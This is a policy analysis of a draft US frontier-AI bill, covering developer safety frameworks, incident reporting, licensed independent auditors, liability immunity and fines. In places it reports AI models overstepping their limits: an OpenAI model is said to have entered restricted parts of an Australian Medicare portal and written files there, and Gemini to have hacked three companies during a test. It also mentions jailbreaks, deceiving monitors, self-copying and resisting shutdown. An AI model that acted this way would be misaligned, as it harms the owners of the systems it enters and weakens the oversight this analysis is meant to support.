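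### Would self-written standards reward vague promises?

Under the draft, a more precise framework is easier to violate, so lawyers for a large developer would have good reason to replace numbers with words such as "appropriate". OpenAI's framework already has many such phrases, including "where appropriate and practicable" for its risk estimates and "appropriate safety margins". It describes its capability tiers in some detail but does not specify which safeguards each tier requires.

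California's experience supports the objection. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that a company can meet SB 53's formal requirements without writing anything meaningful about its approach to risk. Bullock's example is xAI. Its founder, Elon Musk, often warns that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence, but the company's framework describes its safeguards only briefly and in general terms.

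More specific commitments give critics something to check. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident in its compliance. Such a complaint would be much harder to bring against a company that had published no risk levels and promised little.

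Supporters of these laws reply that a public, binding promise is worth more than a voluntary one. *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, argued that SB 53 keeps companies from quietly abandoning their transparency commitments. The June draft would work similarly, because a developer that weakened its framework would have to publish the change and justify it. This is a good answer to the worry that companies will drop their promises under commercial pressure, but it does not help with a company that promised very little to begin with.

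There is also a case for letting developers write their own standards, at least at first. Anthropic praised SB 53 for leaving developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures. If the methods for measuring severe risks are as immature as the Institute for Security and Technology suggests, a threshold fixed in law could soon be out of date. Developers also know their models best. But they have an interest in lenient standards, so this argument is convincing only if something else makes the standards stricter.

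Two provisions in the draft could improve the quality of developers' frameworks. Commerce could set minimum standards, and auditors would judge whether a framework was adequate as well as whether the company had followed it. Bullock thinks that together these could produce much more meaningful transparency than the state laws do. But he notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns, and it is not clear that a developer would have to act on an auditor's recommendations. If Commerce wrote no rules and developers could ignore the auditors, section 111 would hold companies to the promises in their frameworks, and those without detailed frameworks would have to do little.

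## What must developers report to the government, and how quickly?

Section 111 would also make every frontier developer report "critical safety incidents" to the government. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan counts three kinds of event:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized modification or removal of them
- a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures
- loss of control of a model

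An event can qualify for reporting even if it harms nobody. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state definitions, by contrast, refer to actual harm such as death or injury.

The rule on weights is the clearest of the three. A developer would have to report a spy copying the weights, or an employee opening the files without permission, even if the employee copied nothing. It would not have to report releasing the weights to the public, because it would have authorized that access.

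### When a safeguard fails

The rule on risk-mitigation measures is much wider. The draft doesn't define "failure" or "risk-mitigation measures", and the rule refers to risk in general instead of catastrophic risk. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch what gets through. Users regularly find wordings, called jailbreaks, that defeat these safeguards. On a literal reading, critical safety incidents would include a jailbreak that got a chatbot to explain how to pick a lock, and a ten-minute filter outage during which nobody asked for anything dangerous.

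A court might limit the rule to safeguards against catastrophic risk, since most of the draft's other references to mitigation concern that risk. Even then, developers might have to file a separate report for each successful attack by the experts they hire to test their safeguards before release, because the draft has no exception for tests.

The number of reports could be very large. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behavior. Many of these might not qualify, but CAISI's director would have to review every report a developer sent. If 10,000 episodes qualified and each took one person a day to review, reviewing them all would take about 40 full-time staff a year. The draft does not specify whether one report could cover many similar failures.

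There is a good argument for requiring reports before anyone gets hurt. If a filter let a hundred people ask a model about nerve agents, the government would want to know, even if none of them made one. But the draft's wording is much broader than that argument supports, which is reporting failures, in real use, of safeguards against catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) leaves out this kind of incident, so the sponsors seem to have reconsidered.

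The rule could also favor careless companies, because a developer that has few safeguards or rarely checks them will find fewer failures to report.

### What counts as losing control

The draft doesn't define "loss of control" either. The term clearly covers a model that copies itself to an outside server and resists being shut down. It might also cover an agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps) that deletes a file its user told it to keep. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk mentions evading the control of a developer or user, but its definition of an incident doesn't specify whose control must be lost.

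Including users would add many cases. The Loss of Control Observatory, a monitoring project funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, logged more than 300 cases of AI systems escaping their users' control in July 2026. That was almost double June's total, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The observatory relies on users' posts on X, so its count partly reflects how many people post about such events. Not every case would involve a frontier model.

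Future of Privacy Forum also notes that the draft does not list deception, such as a model misleading its developer to evade monitoring. Successful deception would probably be reportable anyway, because the monitoring would have failed. But if the monitor catches the model, the developer may have nothing to report because the safeguard worked, even though the attempt could be an important warning.

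### The two deadlines

A developer would have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to CAISI. The report would have to give the date, explain why the event qualifies, and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer could amend the report later, so it could file before finishing its investigation. The draft does not expressly require the report to identify the cause or the victims, though Commerce could set minimum standards for reports. Members of the public could also report incidents, but the director would not have to review their reports.

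The deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury to even one person. A cyberattack that threatened only money or data would still have the 15-day deadline, however large the losses.

The draft would require developers to send the 24-hour report to "a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction over such incident". The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists only CAISI as the recipient for both deadlines, as does the Future of Privacy Forum. Bullock writes, less precisely, that reports would go to the government, law enforcement or both.

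This difference could keep CAISI from learning about the most urgent incidents. The 15-day rule applies "except as provided in" the 24-hour rule, so a developer could argue that reporting to the police replaces reporting to CAISI. The more natural reading is that both reports are required, but the draft should say so. State attorneys general and Congress would depend on what the director receives, so they might not hear about these incidents either.

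Reporting to law enforcement makes sense when a person is using a model to plan an attack, because police can find and arrest that person. A local police department could do much less about a model disrupting hospital networks in several states. The draft does not name an agency or set up a single emergency contact.

Both deadlines run from discovery, which the draft does not define. Suppose an engineer notices strange activity on 1 June, the security team confirms a break-in on 5 June, and the company's lawyers decide on 12 June that it is a critical safety incident. The report could be due on 16, 20 or 27 June, depending on which event counts as discovery. A company's internal procedures could therefore affect its deadline. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and began rolling out a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI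 discloses six new safety incidents*).

Sometimes another organization will discover an incident before the developer does. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test run. Under the draft, Google would have to report such an incident once it found out, but the lab would not have to report it or tell Google.

The 15-day reports would probably not start immediately, because the director would have 180 days after enactment to open the reporting channel. Commerce could take about 150 of those days to establish the center and appoint the director. The 24-hour duty does not depend on the channel, so it would apply from enactment.

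### Risks from internal use

Companies can use a new model for months before releasing it, for example to write software or help with AI research. The draft requires no transparency report during that time, but it would have CAISI's director set up a second confidential channel, also within 180 days, through which large developers could report catastrophic risk from their own use of their models.

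But the draft does not expressly require developers to use this channel, and it sets no schedule for reports. The 15-day deadline covers only critical safety incidents. Suppose a company's tests show that an unreleased model, which 2,000 employees can use, can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The company would have no express duty to tell CAISI if no safeguard has failed, nobody has tampered with the weights and the model remains under control.

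California requires large developers to send a summary of any such risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The June draft provides a channel for sending these summaries but doesn't require developers to use it. The July bill adds a requirement much like California's, which suggests that the omission was an oversight, though the sponsors may have left the requirement out as a compromise.

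Commerce might try to create the duty by regulation. It could set "standards, formats, and procedures" for the channel, but a developer could argue that this power covers only how to submit a report, not whether to submit one. Without such a rule, the government would have to rely on what large developers wrote about internal use in their frameworks and on what auditors found.

### Who would see the reports

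The director would have to restrict the reports to staff with a specific need to know. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive them, including reports from the public and any on internal use. The draft does not limit attorneys general to reports of incidents that affect their own states.

However, states could opt in only under regulations from Commerce, which has no deadline for writing them. A delay could keep states out for much of the three years the section is in effect. The draft mentions secure transmission to the attorneys general but does not clearly explain how they must protect the reports afterward.

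Congress and the president would get much less detail. The director would send them anonymized, aggregated summaries of the incidents by 1 January 2028 and every year after that. The summaries could not compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. With so few frontier developers, the director might have to remove a lot of detail to keep readers from guessing which company was involved. If the draft became law in mid-2027, Congress would receive three summaries before the section lapsed in 2030.

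Section 111 does not require the director to publish the summaries or warn other developers. If thieves stole one company's weights through a flaw in widely used software, its competitors might keep using that software without knowing about the theft. The director could order an extra audit of a large developer after an incident, but section 111 does not let the director order a developer to stop using a model.

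### Does the confidentiality clause block enforcement?

Section 102 would protect information that companies give CAISI "pursuant to subsection (c)", which lists the director's duties. CAISI could not publish this information without the company's consent, and the information would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. Federal, state, local and tribal governments could not use it to regulate the company activity it relates to.

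If the clause covered incident reports, it could severely weaken section 111. A report filed 40 days after a theft of model weights might be the best evidence that the developer missed the deadline, but the developer could argue that the clause bars the government from using it.

The clause probably does not cover incident reports. Developers would file them under section 111, and the list of duties in subsection (c) does not mention them. The draft would also send the reports to state attorneys general and let them enforce the section, which would make little sense if they could not use the reports. A developer could still argue that incident reports inform CAISI's research on AI risks, which is one of the listed duties.

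A narrow reading of the clause would disadvantage developers, because their incident reports would lose the clause's FOIA protection as well. Section 112 exempts audit reports from FOIA, but section 111 has no similar sentence for incident reports. FOIA's general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, would protect some of the content. California's SB 53 expressly exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, according to the text on Counsel Stack.

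The conflict is more direct for audits. Under subsection (c), the director would receive audit results and refer matters to the Attorney General for enforcement. Large developers would also have to send the director their own reports after each audit. Read literally, the clause would stop the government from using a developer's report against that developer, even though the same section provides for enforcement. A court would probably give priority to the specific power to refer cases, but arguing over the clause could delay enforcement of a law that would last only three years.

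The clause makes more sense for voluntary cooperation, since companies will share more if they know the government cannot use the information against them. But it could make the deadlines harder to enforce. Suppose a company tells CAISI during voluntary testing on 1 March that someone has stolen its weights, then files its incident report on 1 April. The report would be 16 days late, but the government might need evidence other than the March conversation to prove it. Adding a sentence that exempts information required by sections 111 and 112 from the clause would remove most of the conflict. The sponsors could then protect incident reports from FOIA separately.

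### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered restricted parts of an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that the model was researching healthcare costs. OpenAI said the model reached aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had found evidence that the model reached patient records.

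Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's statement and press reports, reports that the agent accessed the portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and testing. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, and staff read the message the next day. OpenAI later said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

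The June draft was never in force, but applying it to the breach is a useful way to test its wording. OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) calls the system a "research model", so we have to assume that OpenAI trained it with more than 10^26 operations.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone tampered with the weights. The breach more likely counts as a failure of risk-mitigation measures, if OpenAI had safeguards meant to keep the model out of systems it had no permission to enter. OpenAI could reply that none of its safeguards covered this situation, so none failed. Whether OpenAI lost control of the model is also debatable. The model did something OpenAI had not authorized, but it was apparently still working on its assigned task, and there is no sign that it resisted being stopped.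 Fischer and Presta write that no AI breakout has clearly met the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident.

If the breach did qualify, the 15-day deadline would run from its discovery in mid-August. Assuming OpenAI discovered it on 15 August, the company would have had to report to CAISI by 30 August, 11 days before it emailed Australia. The 58 days between the breach and its discovery would not count toward the deadline. The 24-hour deadline would almost certainly not apply, because access to health statistics and file names does not put anyone in imminent danger. It might have applied if the model had changed patients' medication records.

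The draft would not have addressed Australia's main complaint, that OpenAI took too long to tell it. Section 111 does not require a developer to notify the victim of an incident, or require CAISI to pass on the warning. OpenAI could have met the federal deadline on 30 August and still waited until 10 September to email a public inbox, as it did.

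## How would the independent audits work?

Under section 111, developers would write their own frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. Section 112 of the June draft would add an outside check by requiring every large frontier developer to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO).

### Where the idea came from

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Clark and Hadfield argued that governments lack the money and technical skill to keep up with AI, and that self-regulation lacks political accountability. They proposed a market in which a government decides what outcomes it wants, licenses several private regulators, and requires each AI company to buy oversight from one of them. A later version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), states that the government needs enough expertise to judge the private regulators' results, and that the threat of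 losing a license has to be realistic.

Fathom, an organization that promotes IVOs, helped take the idea to state legislatures. It sponsored California's SB 813, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). An early version of the bill would have given companies that used private certifiers immunity from civil suits over harm caused by a certified AI model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 does not include that immunity. It gives a state agency until 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs and does not require any company to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Connecticut's legislature chose a pilot program that is also voluntary, Fathom announced.

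The closest model for section 112 is the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), introduced in January. The June draft repeats the bill's licensing conditions and several of its grounds for revoking a license almost word for word. Virginia did not adopt these provisions. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) orders only a feasibility study, with a report due by 1 November 2026.

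The June draft would require the largest developers to use an audit system that no state had tried. Illinois lawmakers had passed an audit requirement about a week before the draft came out, but it did not provide for licensing the auditors.

### Getting and losing a license

Under the draft, CAISI's director would license the auditors, although IAPP's *A view from DC* describes them as "state-licensed". An applicant would have to submit a plan explaining how it would check a developer's compliance and judge how well the developer controls catastrophic risk. The plan would also have to explain how the auditor would prescribe fixes, confirm that the developer makes them, and keep its methods up to date.

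CAISI would set minimum requirements for audits, but the draft does not prescribe a test for models. Each IVO would propose its own methods, so two auditors could examine the same model and reach different conclusions. The draft deliberately leaves the choice of methods to IVOs, on the theory that a market of regulators will find better ones than a government would.

Before granting a license, the director would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. The draft leaves the details to CAISI's regulations, which must cover conflicts of interest, disclosure of funding, and self-audits of an IVO's staff and leaders. Complete financial independence is impossible if developers pay for their own audits, so CAISI would have to decide how much financial dependence to allow.

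The director would also have to find every element of the plan adequate to ensure that the models the IVO audits reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation for each category of catastrophic risk. This is a demanding standard for an auditor, which can recommend changes but cannot order them. Requiring the plan to cover every category could also exclude specialists. Virginia's bill would have let an organization get a license for only the risks it was qualified to assess. Under the June draft, a group excellent at studying loss of control but with little knowledge of pathogens would apparently need partners to qualify.

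CAISI's regulations would have to make the director revoke a license on any of these findings:

- The plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
- A material change compromises its independence from the industry.
- Models it verified fail, or have failed, to reach acceptable levels of mitigation.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
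- It has failed to meet its obligations under section 112.
- Some other finding establishes that it cannot verify acceptable mitigation.

The fourth ground for revoking a license has a drafting problem. In Virginia's bill, an IVO could certify a model as "verified" and later withdraw that status, but Section 112 has no such certification. If "verified" just means "audited", an IVO that correctly reports that a model is inadequate would give the director a reason to revoke the IVO's license. The sponsors presumably meant models that the IVO had wrongly approved, but the draft should say so.

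### Checking compliance and judging adequacy

A large developer would have to retain an IVO within a year of enactment and twice a year after that. The first audit contract and the first frontier AI framework are due on the same date, so an auditor might start work on a framework that is only days old. One subsection mentions audits "more frequently than once every 12 months", which seems to be left over from a version with yearly audits.

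The IVO would check whether the developer complies with sections 111 and 112, including whether it follows its own framework. It would also judge whether the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and risk response are good enough.

A developer might promise 1,000 hours of expert attacks on a model's safeguards before release. To check compliance, an auditor could look at contracts, test logs and dates, and find that the experts spent 1,050 hours. To judge adequacy, the auditor would have to decide whether 1,000 hours is enough, whether the experts had the right skills, and what a successful attack would let a novice do. The developer could keep its promise and still be judged inadequate. A company with a vague framework would probably pass the compliance check easily, so the adequacy judgment could make section 112 more than a check on promises that developers write for themselves.

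Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the 2020 proposal, defends the draft in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) and describes verification as an independent crash test of the products rather than an audit of whether a lab kept its word. The draft does require such an audit, but it is less clear about independent product testing. The adequacy assessment covers the developer's framework, practices and safeguards. The IVO could ask for access to systems and run its own tests, but section 112 does not expressly require it to test any model. CAISI could add that requirement to the minimum standards.

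### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

Section 101 defines acceptable mitigation as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. The draft gives no formula, but the natural reading is a comparison of expected values:

probability of benefits × size of benefits > probability of catastrophe × size of catastrophe

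A hypothetical model with an 80 percent chance of producing $25 billion in benefits has an expected benefit of $20 billion. An engineered pathogen that killed one million people would cause a loss of $10 trillion, at $10 million per life. The model passes if the chance of that catastrophe is below 0.2 percent, or 1 in 500. The table also shows the result if the expected benefit is ten times larger.

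| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Expected loss | Expected benefit of $20 billion | Expected benefit of $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | Pass | Pass |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | Pass | Pass |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | Fail | Pass |
| 1 in 10 | $1 trillion | Fail | Fail |

Two careful auditors could easily disagree about whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. Nobody has data on how often AI models cause pandemics, so an auditor would have to combine test results with guesses about how many people would try to misuse the model, how many would succeed, and how far the disease would spread. Forecasts of benefits are also uncertain, and the developer has an incentive to overestimate them. The draft does not specify who should estimate the benefits, or what the auditor should do when some plausible estimates lead to a pass and others to a fail.

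It also doesn't specify the baseline for measuring a model's benefits. If a competitor already sells a similar model, customers might get $20 billion worth of use from the new one, but it might add only $1 billion in benefits to the world. The same question arises for risk, because a terrorist might be able to get the same help from the competitor's model.

Another problem is that section 112 seems to require judging each category of risk separately. Suppose the expected benefit is $20 billion and the expected losses from weapons, from unsupervised attacks and crimes, and from evading control are $10 billion each. The benefit is larger than the loss in each category but smaller than the total expected loss of $30 billion.

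The test also doesn't require developers to take cheap precautions. In the table, a model with $200 billion in expected benefits passes with a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe. If a $10 million safeguard could reduce that chance to 1 in 1,000, it would save $90 billion in expected losses, but the model would pass without it. A rule requiring developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable would require such a safeguard.

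There is still a case for weighing benefits. A requirement of zero risk would rule out every frontier model, and some models may reduce catastrophic risks, for example by helping scientists develop vaccines. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against harms, but they can use clinical trials, in which common harms occur often enough to count. An IVO would have to make a similar judgment about events that may never have happened.

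### One audit from start to finish

A large developer would have to give the IVO timely access, on request, to unredacted material, records, personnel, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer could impose security and confidentiality rules, but only if they were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report.

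That report goes to CAISI's director. It must cover the audit's scope and methods, the developer's compliance, the adequacy of its safeguards for each category of catastrophic risk, any weaknesses, and recommended fixes. The lead auditor must certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, and that the IVO is qualified and free of conflicts of interest.

The draft sets no deadline for finishing the audit or sending the IVO's report, only for the steps that come afterward. The table uses the example of an audit that ends on 1 March and has one finding overturned by new information in June.

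| Step | Deadline in the draft | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| IVO completes the audit | None | 1 March |
| Developer sends CAISI a post-audit report | 30 days after completion | 31 March |
| Developer tells the IVO what it has fixed | 14 days after filing that report | 14 April |
| IVO determines that an earlier finding no longer holds | None | 1 June |
| IVO sends CAISI a supplemental report | 7 days after the determination | 8 June |
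| Developer sends CAISI its response, with the IVO's opinion | 7 days after the supplemental report | 15 June |
| Developer tells the IVO what it has fixed | 21 days after the supplemental report | 29 June |

In the post-audit report, the developer must summarize the findings and describe what it has done or intends to do about them. It must attach the IVO's signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. The developer later reports what it has fixed to the IVO, not to CAISI. If a company promised six fixes in March and made only two by mid-April, the director might not find out until the next regular audit, unless the IVO reported that the company's promises had become misleading.

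The June steps address a weakness of periodic audits. Models change often, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Under the draft, the IVO must file a supplemental report when it determines that an earlier finding of adequacy or compliance no longer holds because of new information, new capabilities or material changes to a model. It must also file one if its recommended fixes would no longer be enough, or if something in the developer's post-audit report has become inaccurate. The seven-day deadline runs from the IVO's determination, but the draft does not limit how long the IVO can take to reach it.

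The director could also require extra audits, for example after a critical safety incident or to reproduce an earlier auditor's findings. The developer would "obtain" such an audit, so it could apparently hire the IVO that did the earlier audit to check that audit, unless CAISI's rules prevented this.

### What if the auditor finds a model inadequate?

Section 112 does not forbid a developer from deploying a model that its auditor considers inadequate. A developer could face fines for failing to retain an auditor, refusing access, failing to keep records, failing to file its post-audit report, or making a material misrepresentation in that report, but ignoring the auditor's advice is not listed as grounds for a fine. The developer must describe the corrective actions it has taken, "if any", which suggests that it could take none.

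Hadfield writes that if a verifier finds a product too dangerous to release, an attorney general can ask a court to block its deployment. The draft by Obernolte and Trahan supports this less than Hadfield suggests. It allows injunctions to ensure compliance with section 112, so a court could order a company to give its auditor access. But nothing in the section requires a company to mitigate risks adequately before release.

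Section 111 offers an indirect way to block a release. If a large developer's own framework rules out deploying a model with a certain level of risk, releasing such a model would break the law, and a court could stop it. This would work only against developers whose frameworks include such a rule.

CAISI's licensing rules must include "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". This phrase more likely concerns the auditors than the developers, because developers have no license to lose and the phrase comes almost word for word from the rules for licensing IVOs in Virginia's bill. CAISI's director could still read it as a power to order developers to act, and might try to require fixes by regulation.

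The IVO's duty to refer cases to law enforcement is also narrow. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes auditors notifying attorneys general if a system falls out of compliance or poses an imminent threat. Under the draft, the IVO must refer a developer within seven days if the developer's failure to comply with section 112 poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that cooperated fully with its auditor while running a dangerous model might not be violating section 112. The IVO would still have to describe the danger in a supplemental report if it overturned an earlier finding.

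The sponsors seem to have known that CAISI might need more power. Section 111 would require the director to report to Congress each year, starting by January 2028, on any gaps in the center's legal authority to ensure acceptable mitigation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further in a June 2026 essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. He called for mandatory third-party testing and the power to block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards. When the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, Fathom praised it but asked that the government have more tools to make companies close gaps early.

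The public would not see an adverse finding either. Audit reports and supporting material held by CAISI would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the draft does not require anyone to publish a summary of an individual audit. CAISI would publish only periodic, aggregated findings, with redactions. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the IVOs' reports. An FAQ from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says they could receive all the nonpublic information from the audit provisions, but the opt-in provision does not mention the developers' own post-audit reports.

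Keeping some of this secret makes sense, because a detailed account of a model's weak safeguards would help attackers. But an auditor could publish its overall conclusion without the details. Under a framework that Anthropic released alongside Amodei's essay, evaluators would publish a review of the developer's risk report, with few restrictions on what they could write beyond protecting confidential information.

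An adverse finding could be costly for a developer even without a ban on deployment. If the model later caused a disaster, the victims' lawyers might obtain the audit report through the courts, because an exemption from freedom-of-information requests does not by itself keep a document out of a lawsuit. The report could be strong evidence that the company knew its safeguards were inadequate, so the developer's lawyers would probably take this risk seriously.

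### Are outside evaluators ready?

In early 2026, most outside assessments of AI companies relied on public information and publicly available products, according to Brundage and colleagues. When developers gave evaluators more, they usually did so under individual contracts whose terms were rarely public. Developers could also strongly influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and what the evaluator published. Section 112 would greatly improve this by giving auditors a legal right to information they now have to negotiate for.

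Audit methods are a harder problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and mostly examine particular systems. At the second, they use more nonpublic information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at the organization. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper finds that the top two levels are not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

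The access rights in section 112 resemble the second level, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. But a lead auditor would have to certify that a report omits no material information, and nobody can yet be sure that a company has not hidden something important.

Hadfield concedes that the tests needed for serious oversight do not exist, and the Institute for Security and Technology found much the same. Evaluators can attack a model and learn a lot, but they cannot tell when they have tested enough to call it safe. An IVO could do a useful compliance audit today, but its opinion on adequacy would depend heavily on expert judgment.

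The field is also small. Hadfield writes that the strongest independent work comes from a few small organizations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. In a letter opposing a California auditing bill, the state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". Hadfield wants mandatory verification and these groups opposed the bill, so their agreement is fairly good evidence of a shortage of auditors.

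The audits may not require a huge number of people. If ten large developers each had two audits a year, and each audit took ten specialists two months, the work would occupy about 33 full-time specialists. Continuous monitoring would require more. Finding qualified people would be the bigger difficulty, because they would need to understand frontier models, cybersecurity and biological weapons, and AI companies compete for many of the same experts.

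Supporters reply that the law would create the missing industry. Hadfield argues that requiring companies to buy audits will attract investment and talent to auditing, whereas giving CAISI more money to run tests would not help much if the tests do not exist yet. The sponsors' FAQ adds that private organizations are more agile than a federal regulator. Demand would probably bring in new auditors, but it is less certain that good ones would be ready within a year. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models a market of private regulators, does not settle whether these would be existing institutions or start-ups founded by people from AI companies. People leaving AI companies have the right skills, but strict independence rules could disqualify them, especially if they still own shares in a former employer.

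### Would auditors please their clients?

A developer would choose its IVO and presumably pay it. Nothing in section 112 stops the developer from later switching to a more lenient one. Clark and Hadfield recognized that companies might capture their private regulators. They examined the 2008 financial crisis, in which credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to risky securities whose issuers paid their fees. They also studied the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, another failure in a system that combined public and private regulation. They found more hopeful lessons in the private certification of medical devices and the regulation of legal services in the United Kingdom.

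The main safeguard in their proposal is revoking the licenses of lenient regulators. This works best when bad results show up quickly, but catastrophes are rare. Suppose a lax auditor's clients have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a strict auditor's clients have a 0.1 percent chance. Over two years, the lax auditor would have a 98 percent chance of a clean record, compared with 99.8 percent for the strict one. CAISI could not tell them apart by waiting for disasters, so its own experts would have to examine the auditors' methods and repeat some of their tests.

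Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and urgent work to make auditors less financially dependent on their clients. Many of the paper's authors work for organizations that evaluate AI, so they know the problem firsthand but would also gain from a larger auditing industry. California's new law lets an IVO accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses but bans payment that depends on the result. Anthropic suggests government funding or a common pool of money in its framework. CAISI could adopt some of these ideas under its power to write conflict-of-interest rules, but the draft would be stronger if it at least banned payment tied to results.

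### Nearly complete immunity

Section 112 would protect a licensed IVO from lawsuits over losses that result when a catastrophic risk from a model it audited occurs. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes this as immunity from claims of loss from an audited model, which is too broad because the protection covers only catastrophic risk. An IVO that negligently leaked a client's trade secrets could still be sued. The provision would not give the developer immunity.

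Victims could sue an IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by its willful misconduct. They would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and could not demand documents from the IVO before it had a chance to seek dismissal. An IVO could not be held liable if it had acted consistently with its legal obligations and CAISI's guidance. Because nobody could sue over property damage alone, if an IVO deliberately hid a flaw that later allowed a $5 billion cyberattack, and no one was physically hurt, the victims could recover nothing from the IVO.

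The draft takes its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other medical products during public health emergencies. It also copies that law's requirement that a victim's complaint describe misconduct relating to "the covered countermeasure administered to or used by" the injured person, which makes no sense for an AI audit.

The argument for immunity is that few organizations would accept the work without it. A single successful claim after a catastrophe could be thousands of times a small auditor's budget, and insurance might be unavailable or too expensive. This is a strong reason to limit damages for honest mistakes, but a weak reason to protect careless auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends targeted legal protection that depends on following established best practices and does not leave a liability gap. Under the draft, an IVO would qualify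 for immunity simply by having held a license at the time of the audit.

Section 112 would also lapse after three years, and the draft does not specify whether the immunity would continue for audits already completed. An auditor might therefore face a lawsuit in year five over a report it wrote in year two. Potential IVOs and their insurers would want this clarified before entering the market.

### No deadline for the licensing rules

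Developers would have one year to retain a licensed IVO, but CAISI would have no deadline for writing its licensing rules. If CAISI had no director for the first five months, as the draft allows, the new director would have seven months left to propose rules, consider public comments, issue final rules, review applications and decide whether each plan is adequate for every category of catastrophic risk. California gave its agency almost 16 months to write criteria for a voluntary program.

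With no delay, developers would have time for about four rounds of audits before section 112 lapsed, or about two if CAISI issued the first licenses two years after enactment. The draft also does not specify what a developer should do if the one-year deadline arrives and no licensed auditor exists. Under a literal reading, every large developer would be breaking the law. A court would be unlikely to punish them, but the sponsors could avoid the problem by starting the one-year period when CAISI licenses the first few IVOs.

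## How would the duties be enforced, and how are whistleblowers protected?

The June draft gives CAISI no power to fine developers. The center's director could refer suspected violations to the US Attorney General, who would have to go to court to collect a penalty. Some state attorneys general could also sue. Workers who suffer retaliation could separately seek a remedy through the Labor Department.

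### How large could the fines be?

Section 111 of the draft by Obernolte and Trahan sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation and counts each day a violation continues as a separate violation. A 90-day breach could therefore lead to a penalty of up to $90 million.

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $109 million a day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). At that rate, it would take in enough to cover the maximum fine for a 90-day breach, $90 million, in about 20 hours. For a developer with $60 million in yearly revenue, that fine would equal a year and a half of revenue. The draft does not direct courts to consider a company's size, the harm it caused or whether it broke the law on purpose.

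The office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the fines as up to $1 million per day, which is right for a single breach. A developer committing three breaches at once could owe $3 million a day. The draft does not specify how to count breaches, so a framework that leaves out three of the ten required matters might count as one breach or three.

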